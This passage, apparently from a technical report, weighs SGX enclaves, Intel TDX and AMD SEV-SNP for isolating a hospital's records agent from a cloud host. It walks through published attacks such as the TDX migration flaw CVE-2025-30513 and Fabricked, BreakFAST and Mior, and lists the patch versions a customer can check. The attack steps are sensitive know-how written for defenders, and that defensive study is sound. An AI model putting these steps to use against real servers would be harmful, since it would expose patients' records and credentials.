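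TEESlice, one of the systems in the survey by Forough and colleagues, is designed to keep the weights secret. It starts from a public model, which can run unprotected on the GPU, and trains the owner's private additions as separate pieces that stay inside the TEE. The owner has to plan this split before training. The hospital is licensing a finished model whose weights are all private, so the model has no public part that could run on the GPU.

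Calculating Wr takes as much arithmetic as the multiplication the enclave was meant to avoid, so designers have a strong incentive to prepare a few masks and reuse them. An attack published in 2026 exploits precomputed secrets of this kind, starting from the old cryptographic mistake of reusing a mask. Suppose the enclave uses 58 again to hide a second input, 9. The GPU has now received 65 and 67, and the difference between them, 2, is also the difference between the private inputs. If the attacker knows one input, perhaps because it came from a public web page, they can subtract it to find the mask and then recover every other input hidden with that mask.

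Mixing several stored masks in new proportions each time does not solve the problem. Suppose a layer's input is a list of 5,000 numbers and the enclave builds every mask from the same ten stored lists. All the masks then lie in a ten-dimensional subspace of a 5,000-dimensional space. An attacker who works out that subspace from a few known inputs can cancel it and read every later input in the remaining 4,990 dimensions. A safe design needs a fresh mask for each input, so it has to do the full multiplication somewhere trusted beforehand, and using the GPU reduces waiting time but not total work.

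### Where each part of the agent could go

An enclave's great strength is its small trusted computing base. With a library operating system, the hospital has to trust the application, that thin layer and the processor. With a confidential VM it also has to trust a complete kernel and every privileged service running on it. Forough and colleagues call SGX the narrowest trust boundary of the six platforms they compare, and consider TDX and SEV-SNP better suited to moving a whole agent service without redesigning it. Going through the hospital's agent piece by piece supports both judgements:

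| Part of the agent | Fit with an enclave | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Service credentials | Good | Small, with few operations and little need for the operating system |
| Checks on what the agent may do | Good | Short code that the hospital can review in full |
| Python control program | Workable | Needs a library operating system and a fixed list of trusted files |
| Document index | Workable with effort | Fits in server SGX, but makes many system calls |
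| Shell | Poor | Starts new processes constantly and runs commands nobody listed in advance |
| Headless browser | Poor | Needs many processes, shared memory and generated machine code |
| Model on the GPU | None | The enclave cannot protect GPU memory |

The first two rows belong together. Suppose a small enclave holds the password for the laboratory system, and the agent requests patient 4471's latest results. The enclave checks that the request only reads data and that this patient is part of the current task, then opens an encrypted connection to the laboratory and returns the results. If an attacker takes over the browser, or even the guest's kernel, the password stays in the enclave. The attacker can still request anything the enclave's rules allow, so the rules matter as much as the encryption.

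An enclave cannot easily enforce rules such as a limit of fifty records an hour, which depends on a clock and a saved count of past requests. The host can falsify the time and restore an old copy of the count, just as it can with a confidential VM's clock and disk. The laboratory's own server is a better place to enforce the limit, because the host does not control it.

The larger difficulty is that the enclave passes the results to the agent, which puts them in the prompt, the shell's temporary files and perhaps a web form in the browser. If those parts run in ordinary memory, the provider can read patient 4471's results there without learning the password. The hospital therefore needs a confidential VM for the rest of the agent, however it handles its credentials. It can still get the enclave's main advantage by putting the credentials and the checks in a second, much smaller confidential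 VM with a stripped-down operating system and no shell or browser. The second VM has more code to trust than an enclave, but it keeps the laboratory password away from the software most likely to be attacked.

### The end of SGX

On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that its upcoming Diamond Rapids Xeon server processors will be the last to support SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and concentrate its work on TDX. Customers will keep receiving security updates over that period, according to *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era"), an article by Antipov (2026) on a Russian security news site.

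This was a change of course for Intel. When it moved away from SGX in its PC processors, it described its Xeon line as "full steam ahead" with the technology. With the fourth-generation Xeons, it presented TDX as an addition to its range, as SecurityWeek's *Intel Adds TDX to Confidential Computing Portfolio* reported at the time.

Antipov says the main problem with SGX is that it is hard to adopt. Developers have to adapt their applications, choose which parts to protect and work within the enclave's restrictions. This effort is worthwhile for a small critical component but becomes a burden across thousands of virtual servers, where TDX can protect existing software largely unchanged. According to Antipov, one of Intel's main arguments for the decision is the spread of TDX among cloud providers, including Microsoft, Google, IBM and Alibaba. Intel is also considering companies' AI agents,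 because they access internal documents and databases, and is working with NVIDIA to coordinate protection across processors and GPUs.

A less flattering account in the French trade publication LeMagIT, *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026), reads the announcement as an implicit admission, after nine years, that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies by protecting whole virtual machines. Both accounts fit the experience of Chrapek and colleagues, who chose TDX for the more complicated half of their experiments even though speed on a single processor gave them no reason to abandon SGX.

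Antipov points out that TDX does not reproduce everything SGX does, because a protected virtual machine includes a full operating system. Organisations that use SGX to verify a single component will have to rethink their design and confirm that the new one still meets their requirements. Intel has published a guide for migrating to TDX and to confidential containers, which package an application to run inside a confidential VM.

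The hospital has no enclaves to migrate, and the announcement removes most of its remaining reasons to build one. A records system can easily stay in service for ten years, and a credential enclave written now would need to be replaced within that time. The rest of the agent would run in a confidential VM from the start.

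## Isolating a virtual machine with Intel TDX

On an Intel server, the hospital's confidential VM is a trust domain. An ordinary hypervisor maintains a guest's nested page table, controls its memory encryption and handles its saved registers. TDX gives these jobs to the TDX module, which is software that Intel writes and signs. The hypervisor must call the module to carry out its decisions about the guest's processor time and memory, and the module rejects calls that would break the guest's protection.

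### The TDX module

The TDX module runs in a processor mode called Secure-Arbitration Mode (SEAM). The module runs in the more privileged part of this mode, trust domains run in the less privileged part, and the hypervisor runs outside both. The hypervisor calls the module with the SEAMCALL instruction, and a trust domain calls it with TDCALL. Every switch between the hypervisor and a trust domain passes through the module.

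The processor blocks the hypervisor and devices from accessing the reserved memory that holds the module's code. A dishonest host might try to install an altered module. Cheng and colleagues explain that two Intel-signed loaders prevent this. The first runs in the processor's internal memory and verifies the second, which checks the module's signature, hash and version before loading it. The module's source code is public, but the hospital has to trust that Intel built the signed version from that code.

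### Building the trust domain

Intel (2026), in the November revision of the module's specification, divides a trust domain's life into building, execution and management while it runs. Building takes four steps:

1. The hypervisor gives the module a page for the domain's root record and picks an unused key number. The module has the processor generate a random key for that number. The key never leaves the processor, and only software in SEAM can use it, so the hypervisor cannot borrow it to decrypt the domain's memory.
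2. The hypervisor proposes settings, such as the number of virtual processors and whether the domain is debuggable. The host can read all the memory and registers of a debuggable domain, which is useful only for testing. The module includes this setting in the attestation report, so that a host cannot secretly build a debuggable domain.
3. The hypervisor supplies the starting software. The module copies it page by page into encrypted memory and adds the contents to the measurement. A host can still tamper with the software at this point, but the measurement will no longer match the one the hospital expects.
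4. The hypervisor declares the domain complete. The module fixes the measurement and only then lets the domain run, which stops the host from slipping in extra code after the measurement.

### One attempt at remapping

A trust domain has two nested page tables. The secure page table covers private memory, and only the module can change it. The shared page table covers the pages the guest uses to exchange data with the host, and the hypervisor maintains it as usual. The processor uses one bit in the guest's address to choose between the tables. The module also records the owner, type and size of every physical page it manages, so that it never assigns one page to two domains.

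Suppose again that the allergy list is on guest page 40, which the secure table maps to page 9,310 of the server's memory. The hypervisor has put a false list on page 5,000 and wants the agent to read that instead. It has several options:

1. It can try to edit the secure page table directly. The table is in protected memory, so the hypervisor reads only zeros there. If it overwrites an entry, the processor raises an error when it next uses that entry.
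2. It can map guest page 40 to page 5,000 in the shared table. This has no effect, because the guest's address for the list marks it as private and the processor uses the secure table.
3. It can ask the module to map page 5,000 at guest page 40. The module finds that position occupied and refuses.
4. It can ask the module to remove page 9,310 and then add page 5,000. The module allows this, because a host has to be able to reclaim memory. It first makes sure that no processor core still has the old translation cached, since the agent could otherwise go on writing to a page the host has taken back. It then marks the new page as pending, and the guest cannot use it until the guest's kernel accepts it.

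Accepting a page fills it with zeros, which would erase the false list. Linux also does not accept the same page twice, so the guest fails with an error. The hypervisor has destroyed the original allergy list, which is a denial of service, but the agent never reads the false one.

A host may also need to move a guest's memory for legitimate reasons. The May revision of the specification (Intel, 2026) includes a separate function for relocating private pages. The module moves the data itself, so the guest keeps its contents.

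### Requests to the host, and registers on exit

Some instructions require action by the hypervisor. For example, when the agent is idle, the guest's kernel halts the virtual processor so that the host can use the core. On an ordinary server, halting would give the hypervisor access to all the guest's registers. Under TDX, the instruction passes control to the module, which raises a virtualization exception in the guest. The guest's handler selects the few values the hypervisor needs and sends them with a TDCALL, and the module forwards only those values.

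The WeSee attack on SEV-SNP injected a similar exception when the guest had not asked for anything. On TDX, the module raises the exception itself, and the host cannot inject one. The guest still has to check the hypervisor's answers, because the module does not guarantee that they are true.

An interrupt can also stop the guest, even while a register holds part of an encryption key. The module saves the registers in memory encrypted with the domain's key, then overwrites them with its own values before the hypervisor runs. It also clears or isolates cached address translations and the processor's records of recent branches. When the domain resumes, the module restores the saved registers. The hypervisor therefore cannot read the key from the registers or change them to make the guest skip a password check.

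At shutdown, the hypervisor calls the module to stop the domain and release its memory. The module frees the key number only after the processor has flushed the domain's data from its caches. Otherwise, leftover data from the hospital's domain could mix with data from the next domain that uses the number.

### Two kinds of memory integrity

TDX offers two levels of protection against altered memory. One level, logical integrity, uses an extra bit, called the owner bit, for every 64-byte line. The server stores this bit in memory meant for error correction. A write with a trust domain's key sets the bit to 1, and any other write clears it. If the hypervisor overwrites part of the allergy list, it clears the bit, and the guest's next read of that part causes an error, so the agent never receives the altered data. Software outside SEAM that reads a line whose bit is 1 gets zeros.

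An attacker with equipment on the memory wires can write both the data and the owner bit. Logical integrity does not detect this or Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Cryptographic integrity detects both in most cases because it adds a 28-bit checksum that depends on a secret key. A random forgery would pass about once in 268 million attempts.

Neither mode provides freshness, so an attacker with an interposer can still replay the nine o'clock allergy list by restoring the old data along with its owner bit and checksum. The hypervisor cannot do this in software because its write would clear the owner bit.

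The hospital should ask its provider which mode the server uses, and prefer cryptographic integrity.

### Partitioning and live migration

Version 1.5 of the module added two large features. One is partitioning, which lets a trust domain contain up to four virtual machines, one of which controls the others. The subordinate machines can run an older operating system that does not support TDX. The hospital could also keep its credentials in the controlling machine, separate from the agent's browser and shell.

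Live migration moves a running trust domain to another server, so that the provider can repair or update the first one without interrupting the agent. An ordinary hypervisor would simply copy the guest's memory. With TDX it cannot read that memory, so each server runs a small helper called a migration domain:

1. The two migration domains check each other through attestation and exchange encryption keys.
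2. The module on the first server encrypts the guest's settings and memory, and the hypervisor sends them to the second server. The guest keeps running, so pages that change have to be sent again.
3. The first module pauses the guest, and the hypervisors transfer its registers and other remaining state.
4. The guest resumes on the second server, even if some of its memory has yet to arrive.

The guest does not take part in any of this and does not know that it has moved.

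Both features add to the trusted computing base. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) report in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* that version 1.5 has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, of which 8,034 define data fields, processor settings and tables. A guest that can migrate also depends on the migration domain's software and on the provider's policy on acceptable destinations. If the policy allows a server with an old, vulnerable module, the provider can move the hospital's records there.

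A feature's code stays in the TDX module even when the feature is turned off for one domain. All the trust domains on a server share one module, so a hostile host can create a domain with migration turned on and use it to attack the migration code. Swidowski and colleagues recommend switches that would disable a feature for the whole server and appear in the attestation report. Intel continues to add features, and the current specification also covers TDX Connect, which extends protection to devices such as GPUs.

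### What three reviews found

Google and Microsoft have both reviewed the TDX module with Intel's help. Google reviewed version 1.0 in 2023. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard et al., 2024) covers version 1.5, which Google also examined in its second review (Swidowski et al., 2025).

| | Google, 2023 | Microsoft, 2024 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
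| Version | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Test set-up | Source code, without a TDX machine | Source code and an emulator | Source code and a TDX server |
| Vulnerabilities | Several | 6 | 5 |
| Other findings | Several weaknesses | 15 recommendations | 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions |

The teams examined different code with different tools, so their counts don't measure whether TDX is getting safer. The kinds of flaw are more informative, and most of the flaws Microsoft found were in live migration.

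One of these let a host forge an attestation report. The data transferred during a migration included the domain's measurement. A host could start a domain with its own malicious software, migrate it using a malicious migration domain, and replace the measurement in transit with that of the hospital's agent. The module would then sign a report with the false measurement, and the hospital would send its disk key and credentials to the host's software. The attack needed only one server and could imitate even a domain that did not allow migration.

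Intel fixed this by making the report always identify the migration domain on the receiving side, which exposes a malicious one. It also added a check that any imported domain allows migration, and removed a related feature that let a host attach a malicious helper to a domain the customer had already checked.

Microsoft also found a flaw unrelated to migration, in how the module handled instruction tracing. Intel processors can record a trace of the instructions they run and write it to a chosen memory address. The module loaded a guest's trace settings slightly too early, while its own code was still running. A host could create a debuggable domain, turn on tracing and set the address to the module's own memory. The processor would then overwrite that memory with trace data that the host could partly control, which was enough to take over the module. The hospital could not have prevented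 this with its own settings, because the attack started from the host's own domain.

### Google's second review

The review lasted five months, according to Intel's account, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026). Google's researchers read the module's code, focusing on changes since version 1.0. They also wrote TDXplore, a set of tools that let them call the module's functions in any order on a real server and test their attacks.

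The researchers used Google's Gemini models to look for Spectre flaws. A processor guesses the result of a check before it has finished it and runs ahead. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache that reveal secret data. Gemini examined 97 functions in about five hours and produced around 200 reports. After three days of sorting, the researchers had 16 distinct cases that might leak private memory. Intel had already fixed nine of them, five were new, and two were not exploitable on current hardware. Three of the review's five vulnerabilities came from the new cases:

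| Vulnerability | What an attacker could do | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | A host could make a migrating domain debuggable | 7.9 |
| CVE-2025-32007 | A host could read up to 8 KB of the module's working memory with malformed migration data | 4.4 |
| CVE-2025-27572 | A malicious guest could leak the module's memory through a Spectre flaw | 4.1 |
| CVE-2025-32467 | A host could leak partial information through a Spectre flaw | 4.1 |
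| CVE-2025-27940 | A host could leak the module's memory through another Spectre flaw | 4.1 |

These attacks scored lower partly because they leak the module's data instead of giving direct control of a guest. But the module temporarily maps trust domains' private memory and keys into its own address space, so even a partial leak could expose a key.

Valamehr counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions. Swidowski and colleagues describe eleven numbered bugs in detail, including some that let a host shut down the module. Intel does not class these shutdown bugs as vulnerabilities because TDX does not promise availability. Intel also declined to class as a vulnerability one leak that revealed the module's randomised memory layout and a secret value that helps detect memory corruption. It regards both protections as backup defences, but an attacker who had found a second flaw could have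 used the leaked information to exploit it.

Google and Microsoft both sell trust domains to their customers, so they have reasons to want TDX to look secure as well as be secure. They still published flaws that broke its central security guarantee. A bigger limitation is that neither team examined MCHECK, the Intel firmware that checks the server's configuration before the module starts. Google's team calls MCHECK "undocumented, closed source, and complex". Google also left out the migration domain's software because it was not considered ready.

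### How CVE-2025-30513 worked

The module can set up a trust domain by building a new one from settings the hypervisor supplies or by importing a migrating one from encrypted data. An imported domain must be migratable and must not be debuggable, and the module checks this when it reads the setting. A newly built domain may be debuggable as long as it is not migratable.

Importing takes a while, so the module pauses if an interrupt arrives and lets the hypervisor resume the import later. During the pause, the module still listed the domain as uninitialised, so the hypervisor could also call the build function on it. The build function was itself flawed because it stored the debug setting before checking the other settings and did not undo the change if a later check failed.

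Suppose the hospital's agent has passed attestation and is working with patient records on an honest server. The provider begins to migrate it to a server with a compromised hypervisor:

1. The second hypervisor starts the import and floods the processor with interrupts, so that the module pauses after reading the debug setting.
2. The hypervisor calls the build function with debugging turned on and another setting that is deliberately invalid.
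3. The module stores the debug setting, finds the invalid one and returns an error. It still lists the domain as uninitialised.
4. The hypervisor resumes the import. The module reads the remaining data without checking the debug setting again.
5. The domain is now debuggable, so the hypervisor can ask the module for the key that decrypts the migration data. With the key, it can read the agent's memory, including the patient records and credentials.

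Step 2 also reset the domain's number of virtual processors to zero, so the imported copy could not run normally. The attacker could still build a working copy from the decrypted data, or cancel the migration and use the stolen credentials against the original. A compromised host could also attack without a second server by starting a migration to itself, never finishing it, and reading the guest's memory while the agent worked.

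Intel had added a check after Microsoft's review, but the attack bypassed it by changing the setting after the module had checked it. The attack also worked when both migration domains were genuine. Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state that marks a domain as soon as an import starts, and the build function no longer accepts a domain in that state.

### What the hospital can check

Intel delivered the fixes to its customers between September and December 2025, before the public disclosure on 10 February 2026. All five fixes are in module versions 1.5.24 or 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor, and in later versions. Google found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws against its customers, and it had never enabled live migration in production.

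The hospital does not have to take a provider's word for any of this. Each part of the TDX software has a security version number, which Intel raises when it fixes a serious flaw, and the attestation report includes these numbers. After the disclosure, Intel planned to start a process it calls TCB recovery, after which servers with older versions show a reduced security level when a customer checks their reports. Before releasing secrets, the hospital's verifier should require:

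- a module version that includes the fixes;
- the debug setting turned off;
- the migration setting turned off, unless the hospital needs live migration;
- an approved migration domain and policy, if migration is on.

Turning migration off would have prevented exploitation of CVE-2025-30513 even on an unpatched server. The hospital can probably do without migration, since a records agent can restart after planned maintenance, as long as staff know when it is unavailable.

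A good report may be out of date within hours. Swidowski and colleagues point out that a guest gets no notice when the host's TDX software changes or when the guest has moved to another server. Some updates do not appear in new reports until the host restarts the software that signs the reports. The hospital should therefore request a fresh report at regular intervals, and again after Intel announces a serious flaw.

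Providers have a reason to delay updates, because a faulty module could disrupt every trust domain on a server. Version 1.5 lets a host pause its guests, rather than shut them down, while it replaces the module. In June 2026, *x86/virt/tdx* (Gao, 2026) documented module updates for Linux hosts. Before signing a contract, the hospital should ask how soon the provider installs security updates and decide how long the agent may run on a server that is missing one.

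## Isolating a virtual machine with AMD SEV-SNP

On an AMD server, the hospital's confidential VM runs under SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP leaves the nested page table with the hypervisor, whereas Intel moves the page table for private memory to the TDX module. AMD's processors instead check the result of every lookup against a second table, which records who owns each page. Most of SEV-SNP's protection depends on this second table, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly broken SEV-SNP by corrupting the table.

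### What SEV and SEV-ES left open

Neither the original SEV nor SEV-ES, which added encryption of the registers, stopped the hypervisor from overwriting the guest's memory or rearranging its pages.

Suppose the hospital's agent runs under SEV-ES. Page 9,310 of the server's memory holds one patient's allergy list, and page 9,311 holds another's. The hypervisor swaps the nested page table entries for these two pages. Both lists still decrypt correctly, because one key covers the whole guest and each list is still at the address it was encrypted for. When the agent reads the first patient's allergies, it gets the second patient's, even though the hypervisor never decrypted anything.

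AMD designed SNP (Secure Nested Paging) to stop this kind of remapping. Linux has supported SEV-SNP since version 5.19. The first test release of that version came out in June 2022, according to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024).

### The Secure Processor and the guest's key

The AMD Secure Processor performs many of the same functions as the TDX module on an Intel server. It is a small Arm core with its own internal memory, on the same chip as the main cores, and research papers often call it the Platform Security Processor (PSP). AMD writes and signs its firmware. The Secure Processor starts before the main cores, and the hypervisor sends it requests through mailbox registers.

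The hypervisor and the Secure Processor build a confidential VM together:

1. The hypervisor asks for a new guest and supplies a policy, which states, for example, whether the host may debug it. The Secure Processor generates a random encryption key and keeps the guest's policy and other records in a protected page.
2. The hypervisor picks an identifying number for the guest. The Secure Processor loads the key into the memory controller under that number, and the hypervisor never sees the key.
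3. The hypervisor supplies the starting software. The Secure Processor encrypts it and adds each page to the measurement.
4. The hypervisor declares the guest complete. The Secure Processor fixes the measurement, and the guest can run.

If the policy allows debugging, the hypervisor can use the Secure Processor to decrypt any of the guest's pages. The attestation report includes this setting, as it does under TDX.

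After the virtual machine launches, the main processor enforces most of the rules in hardware. The Secure Processor still signs attestation reports and handles tasks such as moving encrypted pages. Dohrmann (2024) notes in *All Your Secrets Belong To Us* that a host can update the Secure Processor's firmware while the server runs and that AMD published parts of the firmware's code in August 2023.

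### The Reverse Map Table

The table of page owners is called the Reverse Map Table (RMP). An ordinary page table maps a guest's address to a location in the server's memory. For each location, the RMP records which guest owns the page, the guest address where it belongs, and whether the guest has approved it.

The RMP has an entry for every page the server could assign to a guest. A server with 512 GB of memory has about 134 million pages of 4,096 bytes, so the table is too big to keep inside the chip. It is stored in main memory, where the entries for its own pages block the hypervisor from accessing it directly. The hypervisor can change other entries only with a special instruction that enforces the rules.

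The guest's approval is called validation. When the hypervisor assigns a page to a guest, the processor marks the page as not validated. The guest cannot use it as private memory until the guest's kernel runs an instruction that validates it. The hypervisor cannot run this instruction on the guest's behalf.

### The same attempt at remapping

The allergy list is again on guest page 40, which leads to page 9,310 of the server's memory. The hypervisor has put a false list on page 5,000 and tries to make the agent read it:

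1. It can edit the nested page table so that guest page 40 leads to page 5,000. Nothing prevents the edit. But when the agent next reads the list, the processor looks up page 5,000 in the RMP, finds that the guest does not own it, and blocks the read.
2. It can settle for the swap that worked under SEV-ES and point guest page 40 at page 9,311, which the guest does own. The RMP gives that page's guest address as 41, so the processor blocks this read too.
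3. It can try to overwrite page 9,310. The processor checks the RMP before the write and blocks it because the page belongs to the guest.
4. It can assign page 5,000 to the guest as guest page 40 and then edit the nested page table to match. The processor allows this, because a host has to be able to give a guest memory. But the new page is not validated, so the agent's next read causes an exception in the guest. The guest's kernel has already validated page 40 once, so it refuses to do so again and stops.

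In the fourth case, protection depends on the guest's kernel never validating the same guest page twice. Accepting a page under TDX fills it with zeros, but validating one under SEV-SNP leaves its contents unchanged. If the kernel validated guest page 40 a second time, pages 9,310 and 5,000 would both be valid for that guest page. The hypervisor could then let the agent write the ten o'clock list to page 5,000 and switch back to page 9,310, which would still hold the nine o'clock list without the penicillin allergy.

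### Registers and privilege levels

When a guest stops running, the processor encrypts the guest's registers and saves them in a page that belongs to the guest. The RMP therefore stops the hypervisor from overwriting them with an older copy. Overwriting them could, for instance, return the agent's software to a point before it had checked a password.

SEV-SNP also lets a guest divide itself into four virtual machine privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3, with 0 the most powerful. Each virtual processor runs at one level at a time. For every page, the RMP records whether each level may read, write, or execute it. Software at level 0 can place restrictions on the other levels that they cannot undo. These levels are separate from the rings that divide an operating system from its applications, so a complete Linux system, including its kernel, can run at level 2.

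The hospital could use these levels to protect the service that holds its laboratory password, instead of using a second, smaller confidential VM. The password service would run at level 0, while Linux and the rest of the agent would run at level 2. The processor would stop even a compromised Linux kernel from accessing the service's memory. Level 0 also suits the trusted code that must filter interrupts if the guest uses AMD's optional defences against attacks such as Heckler. Omega, a research system for AI agents, uses the levels to separate agents within one confidential VM.

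The hypervisor must switch between levels when the guest requests it. If it does not, the password service stops working but does not leak the password. The hospital should ask whether its provider supports the levels and lets customers supply their own level 0 software. Some providers run their own code at level 0, which the hospital would then have to trust.

### Ciphertext hiding

The RMP stops the hypervisor from writing to a guest's private memory but not from reading the encrypted contents. SEV-SNP encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, using a method called XEX:

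C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is the original block, C is the ciphertext, E is encryption with the guest's key, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. T is a mask that depends on the block's address, so the same data has different ciphertexts at different addresses. Nothing in the formula changes over time, however, so the hypervisor can still watch an address for recurring values.

*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) turned this into a stronger attack. A hypervisor can legitimately move a guest's encrypted pages, and the chip re-encrypts each page for its new address. An attacker can therefore move a secret block to an address where it already knows the ciphertext of a guessed value. If the two ciphertexts match, the guess was right.

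Ciphertext hiding prevents software from exploiting this leak by returning a fixed value whenever the hypervisor reads a guest's private memory. AMD introduced the feature with the Zen 5 cores in the EPYC 9005 series, so the EPYC 7003 series (Zen 3) and the 8004 and 9004 series (Zen 4) do not have it. The host has to turn it on, and the guest's policy can require it. Ciphertext hiding does not protect against an interposer on the memory wires, which can still read the ciphertext.

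### How the 2026 attacks misled the Secure Processor

Horvat et al. (2024) built a mathematical model of SEV-SNP's software interface and proved most of the secrecy, authentication, attestation and freshness properties they tested. The one potential weakness they found is that messages between a guest and the Secure Processor's firmware are not tied to a particular server. Four attacks published in 2026 targeted the hardware connections beneath the interface, which the model does not cover.

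AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips. The Infinity Fabric connects the cores, memory controllers, devices and Secure Processor, and its routing rules send each read or write to main memory or a device, depending on the address. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and the UEFI (the start-up firmware from the motherboard's maker, also called the BIOS) can safely configure these routes because both are trusted. SEV-SNP trusts neither, but *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from ETH Zurich, explains that both could still change settings that the Secure Processor relied on.

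Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, first confirmed that nothing verifies the UEFI. They replaced a non-essential part of it, and the server still started with SEV-SNP active. They then found that the fabric applies its rules for devices before its rules for memory. The Secure Processor sets and locks the memory rules, but the UEFI sets the device rules. A malicious UEFI could therefore divert the Secure Processor's writes away from memory during RMP setup, so parts of the RMP stayed empty and protected nothing.

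*Mior* (2026) describes a related attack that sends the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers used a graphics card because they believe the Secure Processor reads values back to check them, and the card could return the right ones. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real RMP remained empty. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. It requires a device such as a graphics card, which servers for AI work usually have.

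*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) demonstrates an attack that uses the Secure Processor's privileges against the guest. The Secure Processor may change any setting on the chip, while the hypervisor may change only some. The attack reroutes the Secure Processor's ordinary memory accesses so that they change the chip's protected settings instead. One of these settings controls the IOMMU's protection of guest memory. With that protection off, any device capable of direct memory access could read the hospital's records.

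Processor cores keep recent data in caches, and the latest version may not have reached main memory yet. The chip normally checks the caches first so that the Secure Processor gets the latest version. In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found a setting that let the hypervisor turn this check off for the Secure Processor. The Secure Processor then accessed the correct addresses but read outdated data from memory, and old data from a cache could later overwrite what it wrote. In the full paper, *STALEUS* (2026), they also used this to inject code into a guest and bias its random number generator.

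| Attack | What the attacker controls at the start | Assumption that failed | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and UEFI | Writes meant for memory reach memory | AMD lists fixes for Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Memory accesses cannot change the chip's settings | Confirmed on Zen 4 and 5; AMD lists one of its two flaws for Zen 3 too |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | The Secure Processor sees the latest data | Zen 4 and 5 |
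| Mior | Hypervisor, UEFI and a plug-in device | Data that reads back correctly is in memory | Confirmed on Zen 5; Zen 3 and 4 possibly affected but untested |

All four attacks can turn on debugging in a guest whose policy forbids it. Suppose the hospital checks the agent's attestation report, sees that debugging is off, and sends the disk key. The host then changes the policy and has the Secure Processor decrypt the agent's memory. Ciphertext hiding does not prevent this, since the Secure Processor does the decryption. The Mior researchers had ciphertext hiding turned on in their tests.

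Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior can also forge attestation. As with the migration flaw that Microsoft found in TDX, the host's own software gets a genuinely signed report that contains the measurement of the hospital's agent.

### Patches, and what a customer can verify

AMD sent server makers the fixes for Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus between 26 November and 15 December 2025, months before the attacks became public. Server makers then had to turn the fixes into BIOS updates for providers to install. Mior needs a separate fix. The Hacker News reported in November 2026 that AMD listed a Secure Processor firmware update dated 12 August and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in December. A provider may therefore have fixed the three earlier flaws but still be waiting for part of the Mior update.

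AMD describes these attacks more mildly than the researchers do. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates Fabricked 5.9 out of 10 for severity and lists only a loss of integrity, even though a host that turns on debugging can read the guest's memory. Its summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but the list of fixes goes back to Zen 3. AMD (2026) rates the more serious of the two BreakFAST flaws 8.5 and acknowledges that an attacker might run code on the Secure Processor itself. According to AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, exploiting Staleus takes precise timing, but Schlüter and Shinde report that their attack always succeeded. The hospital should therefore not rely on the timing for protection.

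The hospital can check for the Fabricked fix in an attestation report, which includes the SEV-SNP firmware version. AMD's minimum version is 0x1D on EPYC 7003, 0x1C on 8004 and 9004, and 0x5 on 9005. A separate mitigation flag also applies on EPYC 7003. AMD removed the corresponding values for BreakFAST from its bulletin on 24 September 2026, and it lists none for Staleus. The same firmware packages fix all three flaws, but AMD does not say that meeting the Fabricked minimum proves the other fixes are in place. The hospital should require at least those versions and also get the provider to confirm the BIOS version in writing.

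Providers' own bulletins often leave out the attacks' names, so the hospital has to match them by CVE number, the standard identifier for a security flaw. The third column of this table comes from Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for its confidential VMs, as they stood in early September 2026:

| CVE | Flaw | Google bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54510 | Fabricked | GCP-2026-019 |
| CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972 | BreakFAST | None |
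| CVE-2025-54509 | Staleus | None |
| CVE-2023-20585 | A separate flaw that lets a hypervisor use the IOMMU to write to guest memory | GCP-2026-021 |

Google published both of these bulletins on 14 April 2026. GCP-2026-021 is easy to mistake for a bulletin about BreakFAST because the flaw it covers also involves the IOMMU. Google's servers may still have the BreakFAST fix without a bulletin, especially since AMD shipped the fixes together, but a customer would have to ask Google.

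### SEV-SNP or TDX for the hospital

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted components, besides the guest | Processor and its microcode; Secure Processor and its firmware | Processor and its microcode; TDX module, its loaders and Intel's other signed firmware |
| Page table for private memory | Hypervisor maintains it; processor checks it against the RMP | TDX module maintains it |
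| Integrity against software | RMP blocks writes by anyone but the owner | TDX module tracks pages; an owner bit, with an optional checksum, exposes altered data |
| What the hypervisor reads from private memory | Ciphertext, or a fixed value with ciphertext hiding | Zeros |
| Internal privilege levels | Four levels within one virtual machine | Up to four virtual machines in one trust domain, one of which controls the others |
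| Migration | Through a migration agent, another confidential VM, if the guest's policy allows it | Through a migration domain on each server, if the domain's settings allow it |
| Main published flaws | Corrupted RMP, misrouted memory accesses, host access to internal settings | Live migration, instruction tracing, Spectre leaks |

Both platforms have allowed hosts to read guests' memory and forge attestation reports. The 2026 attacks on AMD followed *RMPocalypse* (2025), in which researchers broke all of SEV-SNP's guarantees on Zen 3, 4 and 5 by corrupting a single RMP entry during start-up. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues altered a guest's stack pointer, which marks where a program's working data is. In *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, AMD traces this to an internal configuration bit that the hypervisor should not have been able to set. BreakFAST and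 Staleus exploit the same kind of mistake. Skyfall, which became public in the same week as Mior, leaks a guest's saved registers through the processor's cache.

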